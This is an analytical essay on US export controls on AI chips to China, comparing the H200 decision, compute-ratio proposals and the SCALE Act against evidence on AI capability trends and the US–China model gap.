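On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. Caixin Global (2025) described the H200 as about 18 months behind Nvidia's latest technology and six times as powerful as the H20. Trump said the decision would help American workers, manufacturers and taxpayers (SiliconANGLE, *Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell more powerful H200 GPUs*, 2025).

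Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports, citing an unnamed person familiar with the discussions, that Trump had concluded selling the H200 carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to overwhelming Huawei by selling China everything.

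None of these reported reasons depends on returns to compute flattening. Brookings made that argument two months after the announcement. By then, the Commerce Department had adopted a rule for H200 licences that included a volume limit. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the rule in terms closer to Lutnick's. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) quotes him as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

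In comments to the *New York Times* quoted by Brookings, Sullivan called the H200 decision "nuts" and said that the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". In *The Tech High Ground*, he argues that a lasting lead in AI depends on computing power and would speed up progress in nearly every area of science and military power. He also argues that China's leaders had made domestic chip production a priority before the export controls, so the controls did not cause that drive.

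### What an older chip adds

A chip that is 18 months behind the best American one can still be better than anything a Chinese company makes. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) describes the H200 as at least a generation ahead of China's best technology. The claim that Huawei offers comparable systems can also be true, because Huawei can link more of its weaker chips together. But that doesn't show Huawei can make enough of these systems, and its total output is still tiny next to Nvidia's.

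The effect of a sale depends on what Chinese companies would have bought otherwise. Suppose they buy 100,000 H200s instead of Huawei chips with the same computing power as 40,000 H200s. The sale adds the equivalent of 60,000 H200s to China's compute and reduces Huawei's sales by the equivalent of 40,000 H200s. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes either way, its sales don't fall and China gains the full 100,000 H200s.

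Sales therefore do the most to keep China dependent on American chips, and add the least to Chinese compute, when Huawei has chips it can't sell. The opposite is true when Chinese chips are scarce. Huawei's low output and China's growing demand for computing power suggest that a shortage is more likely for now. Supporters of wider sales can reply that Huawei will invest less in new factories if it expects American competition. But that benefit would come later, while the H200s would add to Chinese compute immediately.

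ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Blackwell chips are about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 at training models, but five times as fast at running them. A Chinese company with H200s would thus be much closer to its American rivals in training than in serving customers. Selling H200s to China is therefore less worrying for someone who thinks wide use decides the contest than for someone who fears a single decisive training run.

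### Using AI also takes chips

Even so, a country that wants to use AI everywhere needs many chips. In Nvidia's May 2025 results, Huang said that the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) AI systems generate had grown tenfold in a year. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, American companies have roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies have about 10 percent. The article argues that this helps American companies bear the enormous cost of answering customers' requests, as well as train larger models.

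More chips can run more copies of a model, so the gains from using AI would keep growing until people ran short of useful work for those copies. The belief that wide use matters most therefore supports selling chips to China only if something other than chip supply limits the use of AI there. For example, companies may be slow to reorganise their work, or small models on cheap chips may be good enough for most tasks.

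The Decoder reports that officials at China's industry ministry believe domestic chips can replace Nvidia's for running models. If the officials are right, H200s would add little to China's use of AI, but Chinese companies would also have little reason to keep relying on them.

Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that they still wanted American chips. Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* found that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026. It also found that about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At that rate, sales would be less than $10 billion a year, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated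 that the Chinese AI chip market could be worth up to $50 billion in 2026.

On 17 November, a week after Huang stepped down, Kress said without giving a reason that Nvidia had stopped these shipments. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before then. Washington's permission to sell had therefore produced neither the large market for American companies that Brookings wanted to preserve nor the dependence that Lutnick described.

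In an interview that week, Trump suggested that Washington might still allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, after newer chips have overtaken them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). This would bring back the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022. Without a limit on how many chips are sold, China could still catch up in total compute.

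## Holding a fixed ratio of American to Chinese compute

A government that wants to allow some chip sales to China without letting it catch up can choose a compute ratio and approve only the sales that maintain it. If Washington chose 10:1, China's stock could grow by the equivalent of 100,000 chips for every million that American companies install. Officials would subtract the chips China makes or smuggles in from that allowance and license exports up to the remaining amount.

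A fixed ratio suits smooth returns, because the American advantage then depends only on the ratio. Officials can also see how much a concession would reduce that advantage. Letting the ratio slip from 10:1 to 8:1, for example, would reduce it by about a tenth.

### Matching the chips China makes

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan set out a policy of this kind in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). Both work at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Phillips-Robins advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on chips and AI. They take as given that the Trump administration wants to sell chips, and ask how it could do so without losing the American lead in compute.

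Phillips-Robins and Tan would limit both the quality and the quantity of chips sold to China. American companies could sell chips no better than the best ones China makes in commercial quantities, so a Chinese company couldn't raise the limit with a prototype it was unable to mass-produce. Total sales would have to leave the United States with about 8 or 9 times China's compute. They put the ratio in April 2026 at between 9:1 and 12:1, which left room for some exports.

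They object to measuring an export against Nvidia's newest product, as the administration did when it described the H200 as 18 months behind. The H200 still has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip, the 910C. Huawei also expects its chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's, so a chip that is always 18 months behind Nvidia's best would move further ahead of Huawei's every year. A limit tied to Chinese chips would rise only as fast as China's own industry improved.

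As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, exported chips would add to China's total compute even if they were no better than Huawei's, so protecting the ratio requires a limit on quantity.

### From 10 percent to 5 percent

John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed in an August letter selling China chips only slightly better than its own. He wanted officials to hold Chinese compute to 10 percent of America's and to compare chips on four measures the Bureau of Industry and Security already used: TPP, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth. An annual intelligence assessment would supply the Chinese figures.

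Moolenaar also wrote that the gap in compute should be "overwhelming and ever-widening". A 10 percent cap would widen the gap only in the number of chips. The ratio would stay at 10:1, and if returns are smooth, the advantage would stay the same too.

In April 2026 he introduced the SCALE Act, or *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill defines "slightly better" as up to 110 percent of the performance of China's best qualifying chip. To qualify, a chip must be in steady production at a volume that could meet at least a quarter of annual demand from China and the other countries the bill covers, including Russia and Iran. If no chip qualifies, officials must deny every application.

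Instead of the 10 percent cap, the bill sets a presumption of denial for any licence that would take those countries' combined AI hardware above 5 percent of the hardware in the United States, a ratio of 20:1. It counts every chip installed in China and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, whereas the letter added up Chinese production and chips sold to China.

That second change matters as much as the first. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on eight-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. It estimates that by April 2026 China had made chips worth about 904,000 H100s and legally bought another 460,000, and it cites a world total of 20 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, so the American total was roughly 14 million. China was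 therefore just under the 10 percent cap as the letter defined it. Adding ChinaTalk's estimates of 452,000 smuggled and 1.03 million rented brings China to 2.8 million, or 20 percent of the American total, four times the bill's limit.

The production test would probably block sales too, so the SCALE Act would begin as something close to a ban. Companies applied to export 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to China in the six months to May 2026. A quarter of that is about 860,000. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) cites forecasts that Huawei will make 300,000 or 600,000 910Cs in all of 2026. The applications may exaggerate demand, but they cover only half a year. Even if the 910C qualified, 110 percent of its processing performance would be about 13,200 TPP, too low to allow sales of the H200.

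The bill also contradicts one of its stated aims, which is to crowd Chinese chips out of their home market with American ones. If that worked so well that no Chinese chip could meet a quarter of demand, the bill would require officials to stop the American sales.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its January 2026 rule around two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives specifications that put the H200 well within the rule's performance limits and the MI325X just within them.

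| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| Performance limit | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |

Less advanced chips also qualify for case-by-case review, but only if they were on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit these limits the way it did with the A800 and the H20.

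Exporters must certify that military and blacklisted users won't get access, and describe how their customers screen remote users. They must also certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips first. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25 percent share as an import tariff. CNAS suggests this detour may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

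CNAS considers most of these safeguards unenforceable. A Chinese buyer can pass chips to someone else after delivery, and the rule relies on companies such as Alibaba to report customers even when the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want them to. The promise about American orders is hard to believe when TSMC's chief executive says its advanced capacity is about three times short of demand. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that if memory supply can't grow, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which use the same memory. Together, the delayed chips would have 1.7 times the processing power of the exported ones.

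That is a serious loss for American customers, but it barely changes the ratio. If the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1, selling China 0.1 units raises China's total by 10 percent and reduces America's by 1.7 percent. Most of the change in the ratio comes from China's gain.

### Half of one chip's sales

The rule caps exports of a chip to China at half of American purchases of the same chip. CNAS used Epoch AI's sales data to estimate how many chips that would allow. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, and CNAS assumes that 85 percent, or 1.7 million, went to American customers, which gives a cap of 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X raises the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

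Phillips-Robins and Tan say the rule could allow as many as 2 million sales. They don't show their calculation, but the range of chips they counted may explain the difference. Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200, and the same method would give a cap of 1.8 million for all of them. CNAS calculates a cap of 2.3 million H200-equivalents if the government licenses every eligible chip. It prefers its lower figure because the 25 percent tariff covers only the H200 and the MI325X.

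None of these figures would produce a 2:1 ratio of all compute, because most American compute is in chips that China can't buy under the rule. The table uses the American total of 14 million H100-equivalents and assumes China starts with 1.4 million. It counts an H200 as equal to an H100 because they have about the same processing power.

| Exports to China | China's new total | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
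| 890,000 | 2.3 million | 6.1:1 |
| 2 million | 3.4 million | 4.1:1 |
| 2.3 million | 3.7 million | 3.8:1 |
| 5.6 million | 7 million | 2:1 |

The ratio would approach 2:1 only if nearly every chip Americans use became eligible. Still, the lowest estimate would put the ratio well below the 8:1 or 9:1 that Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend. On the same figures, their target would have allowed between 160,000 and 350,000 H200s.

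### Licences and deliveries

The figure of nearly 900,000 approved chips comes from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868 chips across 21 applications, out of 3,444,160 chips that companies had asked to export. The approved total is close to the 890,000 that CNAS calculated in January, though CNAS was counting H200-equivalents.

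The split between Nvidia and AMD fits the cap less well. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that AMD received approval to sell about 75,000 chips each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and to the ride-hailing company DiDi, or about 225,000 in total. CNAS's figures imply that AMD had sold only about 74,000 MI325Xs worldwide by the end of 2025, which would give China an allowance of roughly 31,000. Either American customers have bought far more of these chips than CNAS thought, or officials approved more than the cap would let AMD deliver.

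Few of the chips seem to have arrived in the first half of the year. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that no H200s had been delivered by May. Export control chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld at Reuters. The released records list the approved orders as not shipped.

Later reports are hard to reconcile. Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October, and 600,000 H200s are reportedly held in Hong Kong. If those sales had covered all of those chips, each would have cost $4,000, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the price of an AI chip in the tens of thousands of dollars.

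To hold a ratio, officials would have to decide which of these chips to count. Counting approved chips would add 880,000 to China's total, while counting chips on the mainland might add only the few tens of thousands that internet companies reportedly have. The SCALE Act treats Hong Kong as part of China but counts installed hardware, so chips in storage there might not count until someone installs them.

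### Counting China's chips

Published estimates of the compute ratio range from about 5:1 to 12:1, mainly because they count different things. The ChinaTalk rows below compare ChinaTalk's figures for China with an American total of 14 million.

| Date | Source | What it counts | United States to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | CNAS, using Epoch AI data | AI supercomputers in each country | 5.3:1 |
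| April 2026 | Phillips-Robins and Tan | Each country's stock of AI chips | 9:1 to 12:1 |
| April 2026 | ChinaTalk | Chips China made or bought legally | 10:1 |
| April 2026 | ChinaTalk | The same, plus smuggled chips | 8:1 |
| April 2026 | ChinaTalk | The same, plus chips rented abroad | 5:1 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Chips that have ended up in each country since 2022 | 7:1 |

A government could define in law what to count, but it would still have to work out how much compute each country has. ChinaTalk is 90 percent confident that China's total, including rented chips, is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents, so the last of its three ratios could be from 3:1 to 8:1. A colleague who worked independently, starting from the compute China needs to train and run its models, also arrived at about 2.8 million. That agreement is reassuring, but both estimates have wide margins.

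Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend AI chips differ by a factor of four. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make up to 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* mentions a reported target of 400,000. If the 600,000 chips separating the lowest and highest estimates were all 910Cs, they would equal about 460,000 H100s, enough to reduce a 10:1 ratio of American to Chinese compute to 7.5:1.

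The disagreement may be partly about where the chips came from. The Commerce Department's figure covers chips Huawei could manufacture within China. In another letter to Lutnick in December 2025, Moolenaar, writing for the House Select Committee on China (2025), cited an analysis that found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. Huawei can assemble chips from such parts until its stock runs out, so its output is weak evidence of what Chinese factories could sustain.

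Moolenaar was responding to a report that officials had approved H200 sales to China partly because they expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. CNAS used much lower forecasts from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg, and expected all of China's production that year to equal 390,000 H200s. To an official who believed the first estimate, American sales would seem to add little to what China could make itself, but they would seem enormous to one who believed the second.

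Smuggling is even harder to measure because everyone involved is hiding it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The gap between the low and high figures is nearly as large as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has made or bought legally. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused Supermicro executives of a single scheme. Some counts, including the one in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leave out smuggled chips.

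ChinaTalk also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, which makes China look closer to the United States than it is if China's supply has grown more slowly. If American purchases have followed the worldwide trend of growing 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 6 percent of the American stock. They would make up 40 percent of the stock of a country that had added the same amount every year for five years.

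Even with a perfect count, the ratio would depend on how different chips are weighted. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100s because they process numbers slowly. But the H20's fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running finished models. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. A single ratio therefore can't describe the compute available for both training and serving customers.

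Moolenaar would ask American spy agencies for a yearly estimate, but Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are suited to this kind of commercial research. They also warn that a single wrong estimate would affect a year of licences, and that the chips would run for several years after that. They suggest a stricter ratio if selling too many chips is the bigger danger, and a looser one if losing business is.

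Better information would narrow the range. ChinaTalk argues that cloud companies should tell the government which Chinese customers they serve. Reuters reports that Nvidia has built software that could indicate which country a chip is operating in, but that the company opposes a proposed law that would require such checks.

### A ratio cannot keep China below a threshold

A constant ratio doesn't stop China from reaching a given level of compute. If the American stock grew 2.5-fold a year and the ratio stayed at 10:1, China would reach today's American total in about two and a half years.

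Suppose a decisive capability requires a cluster equal to 3 million H100s. With 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States, a 10:1 ratio allows China 1.4 million, too few even if the government pooled every chip in the country. A year later the American total would be 35 million and China's allowance 3.5 million, so China could build the cluster by pooling nearly everything it had. After two years, with the ratio still at 10:1, China's allowance would be 8.75 million, and the cluster would use about a third of it.

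Better algorithms would shorten the delay. If they improved threefold a year, each ratio would hold China back by the following amounts.

| Compute ratio | Delay before China reaches the same capability |
|---|---|
| 20:1 (the SCALE Act) | 18 months |
| 10:1 (Moolenaar's letter) | 14 months |
| 8:1 (the lower end of Phillips-Robins and Tan's range) | 12 months |
| 5:1 | 10 months |

The choice between 8:1 and 10:1 thus makes a difference of less than two months. Someone who expects a decisive threshold would care more about whether a year is long enough to repair networks or test a dangerous system, and whether officials would stop selling chips as the threshold approached.

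A fixed ratio raises China's allowance fastest when American companies are building fastest. At 8:1, if the American stock grew from the equivalent of 14 million H200s to 35 million in a year, China's allowance would rise by 2.6 million. If Chinese factories supplied 390,000 of those, imports could supply more than 2 million. Phillips-Robins and Tan do say the administration should tighten its rules over time, which would mean moving away from a fixed ratio.

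The January rule would work differently, even though it lets China buy more at the start. American purchases of the H200 have levelled off as customers move to newer chips, so a cap of 50 percent of those purchases is close to a fixed number. CNAS notes that if exports stay fixed while American compute keeps tripling each year, the American lead will widen. That holds only while the list of eligible chips stays the same. If the government extended the cap to Blackwell chips, which Americans are still buying in large numbers, China's allowance would grow with every American order.

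## Whether AI progress so far looks steady or stepped

The four policies rest on different beliefs about what more compute brings, and some of those beliefs can be tested against the record of AI progress. AI has improved steadily on broad measures of ability since 2023, apart from one change of pace in 2024, though it has sometimes improved suddenly on particular tasks.

### The capability index since 2023

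A single benchmark can track progress only for a while, because at first nearly every model fails it and later nearly every model passes. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's index score to its expected result. It works out how hard each benchmark is from models that have taken several of the same tests. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, B's results let Epoch compare A with C. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum.

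The table lists some of the models that held the highest score when they came out. The scores come from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, except the last, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch published later that month.

| Date | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
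| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |

Two straight lines fit this record better than one. The best scores rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models learn to work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dated the change to April 2024 and estimated that the pace rose from 8 to 15 points a year. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures it examined.

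The change of pace is the closest the series comes to a step, and the United States did not have the new method to itself for long. OpenAI released o1-mini, a reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scored slightly higher.

A steady rise in the index can correspond to exponential growth in another measure of capability. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. If that still holds, a rise of 14 points a year means that the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year.

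Epoch's index contradicts the Brookings claim of February 2026 that scaling had hit a wall. GPT-5.3 Codex had the best score that month, 156.2, which was 6 points higher than GPT-5's score six months before. That is about 12 points a year, close to the trend, and the best score rose another 6 points in the next four months. In its summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) also refers to "diminishing technological returns", which Epoch's scores do not show.

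A few months without a record score is weak evidence of a plateau, because progress comes in separate releases. No model beat Claude Fable 5 between June and August 2026, and by mid-August the best score was 2 points below the trend line. Astra then raised the best score by more than 4 points.

Companies have kept releasing better models since. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The score gain is modest, but if the lower cost reflects less computing per task, the same chips can now do about three times as much of this work.

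### Separating compute from better methods

The index has risen in a straight line since late 2024, as expected if returns to compute are smooth and compute grows by the same factor every year. But the same trend would appear if returns to compute were flattening and better methods compensated.

Ho and colleagues' estimate roughly implies that ten times the training compute would add 8 or 9 points on Epoch's index. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, which would account for about 6 of the 14 points gained each year. Better algorithms, better data and longer reasoning would account for the other 8.

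For some models, compute accounted for a much smaller share of the gain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Tripling compute should have added about 4 points, but GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, used a fifth of GPT-4's training compute but scored 19 points higher.

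These figures cover only the training run that produced the finished model. Epoch AI has found that such runs account for less than half of developers' spending on research and development compute, and that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Some of the gain from better methods therefore also depended on chips, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

Comparing models of different sizes from one family keeps the methods roughly constant. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Coder models in six sizes in September 2024. The last column shows each gain in Epoch AI's scores divided by the number of doublings in size.

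| Size (billions of weights) | Index score | Gain per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.3 | – |
| 1.5 | 102.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 107.2 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 112.7 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 116.1 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 119.2 | 2.6 |

Each doubling in the size of the Qwen models added fewer points than the one before. Meta's Llama 3.1 shows the same pattern, with the gain per doubling falling from about 3.2 points between 8 and 70 billion weights to about 1.4 between 70 and 405 billion. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, especially for small models, but the Qwen gains shrink at every step.

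This is the best evidence in Epoch's data for flattening returns, but it needs a large qualification because developers often train the bigger models in a family on much the same data as the smaller ones. A developer with more compute would normally train a bigger model on more data. Increasing only the model's size wastes some of the extra compute, which exaggerates the flattening.

Developers who only made existing models bigger would probably see their gains shrink, but the leading developers keep changing their methods, and the best score has not levelled off. An official deciding on chip sales has to consider what a Chinese company could do with more chips and current methods together. The record suggests smooth returns from that combination, and it does not support selling chips on the grounds that AI has stopped improving. However, chips may contribute less to the yearly gains than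 supporters of strict controls assume.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model to hold the top score since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The table uses Epoch AI's newer scores for a more recent comparison. Each model listed was the highest-scoring Chinese model when it came out. The fourth column compares each model's release date with the date when Epoch's trend line for leading reasoning models reached the same score. The last column compares it with the release date of the first American model that scored at least as high.

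| Chinese model | Release | Index score | Months behind the trend line | Months behind an American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.1 | 4.4 |

The gap between American and Chinese models grew during 2025 and shrank between March and July 2026. It is always smallest on the day a new Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one. When Astra came out in September, Kimi K3 fell almost 10 points, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace, behind the best American model.

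The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains why such figures vary. A Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one, so the gap depends on what an analyst measures from. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap is one month from the American model just above it, four months from the one just below it, and two months from a smooth line through all of them. The same problem affects a figure from Epoch AI, which found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed models by four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months.

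Caixin Global puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. A percentage gap depends on the test's scale, so a small one doesn't necessarily mean the models are nearly equal. Converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores on the test rise.

The true gap may also be larger than the gap measured by the index. Developers can tune a model to score well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of downloadable models do this more aggressively than other developers do.

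### Whether chips explain the gap

If effective compute grows 15-fold to 30-fold a year, a compute ratio of 10:1 implies a lead of eight to ten months. The lowest recent estimate of the ratio, 5:1, implies a lead of seven months at 15-fold growth. The measured average gap of seven months is close to both results, which gives some support to the view that a lead in chips produces a lead in time. However, the gap also depends on several factors besides the number of chips, and some of them may cancel out.

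Distillation shortens the American lead by giving Chinese developers some of the benefit of American compute without the chips. If American companies blocked distillation, the same compute ratio might produce a longer lead.

Lower revenue probably lengthens China's lag behind American AI companies. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Even if Washington lifted every control, the Chinese companies would struggle to pay for as many researchers and experiments, or as much data.

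The compute used to train a single model can also be far out of proportion to its country's share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was trained with 3.5 × 10^26 operations and DeepSeek-R1 with 4.0 × 10^24, a ratio of almost 90:1. With 15-fold yearly growth, the formula for time leads would put R1 nearly 20 months behind Grok 3. But the two models scored about the same, and R1 came out four weeks earlier. xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, but the example shows that the formula can be far off when comparing two particular models.

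In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That puts the ratio between the largest American and Chinese clusters at 14:1, compared with 7:1 for all the chips that have ended up in the two countries since 2022.

A better test would be whether the gap in models widens when the gap in chips does. So far the timing is hard to interpret. Chinese models fell further behind in the months after Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, as supporters of controls would expect. But they caught up somewhat between March and July 2026, when very few of the newly approved H200s had arrived, so those chips can't be the reason. Training a model takes months, so a change in chip supply would affect the scores only after a delay, which nobody has measured.

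The comparison fits the belief that a large advantage in chips gives a lead of several months. It is too rough to show that a ratio of 10:1 would give a noticeably longer lead than 8:1, and a government holding a fixed compute ratio would have to choose between options like these.

### A network attack completed from start to finish

The index averages over many tasks, and an average can rise smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. An earlier model completed 16 steps on average. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

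Measured by the number of steps completed, this is an improvement like many others, but for an attacker who needs to reach the last step, it replaces a tool that fails halfway with one that sometimes succeeds. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, the chance of completing all 32 steps is the chance of completing one step raised to the 32nd power.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
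|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 80 to 90 percent makes little practical difference to the attacker, but raising it from 90 to 98 percent turns a rare overall success into an even chance. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten has a success rate of about 96 percent per step. Real steps differ in difficulty, so one hard step may have held the earlier model back, and a model that learned that step would improve even more abruptly.

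With only ten attempts, the result is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Testing in a simulation leaves some doubt about real attacks too, because the owners of a real network may notice an intruder and respond.

Sudden gains on one task are common. In Epoch's index, a typical benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as models approach full marks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* recently reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier. On a coding test, the score rose from 56.3 to 69.9 percent.

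Few people would call the robot result decisive, because a better score on that test adds little to a country's power. The network attack is a stronger candidate. It supports the claim that a useful and dangerous ability can arrive quickly while general progress stays steady, which is one part of the case for denying China chips before a decisive threshold. The other part is that the first country to get the ability gains a lasting advantage, which the test doesn't measure. If Chinese models reach the same level five to eight months later, the United States has that long to find and repair the flaws such a model would exploit.

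The test also suggests that officials could see some thresholds coming. A model that completes half the steps of an attack is a warning that a later one may complete them all. Officials would find it much harder to predict how long that will take or how many chips a rival would need.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Most people who expect a decisive lead think it will come from AI doing AI research, which could make a small lead grow on its own. Evidence on whether this has begun comes mainly from the companies that build the models.

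Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second measure, and it has reason to present its product as capable because it is about to sell shares.

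Even so, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Both can be true because if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35 percent faster. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half the work.

The same arithmetic explains why people expect a jump later.

| Share of research work that AI makes instant | Speed of research compared with no AI |
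|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A steady rise in the share of work that AI can do would produce modest gains for years and then very large ones. The table assumes that nothing else holds researchers back. In practice, a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the acceleration and give a country with more chips a greater share of the benefit.

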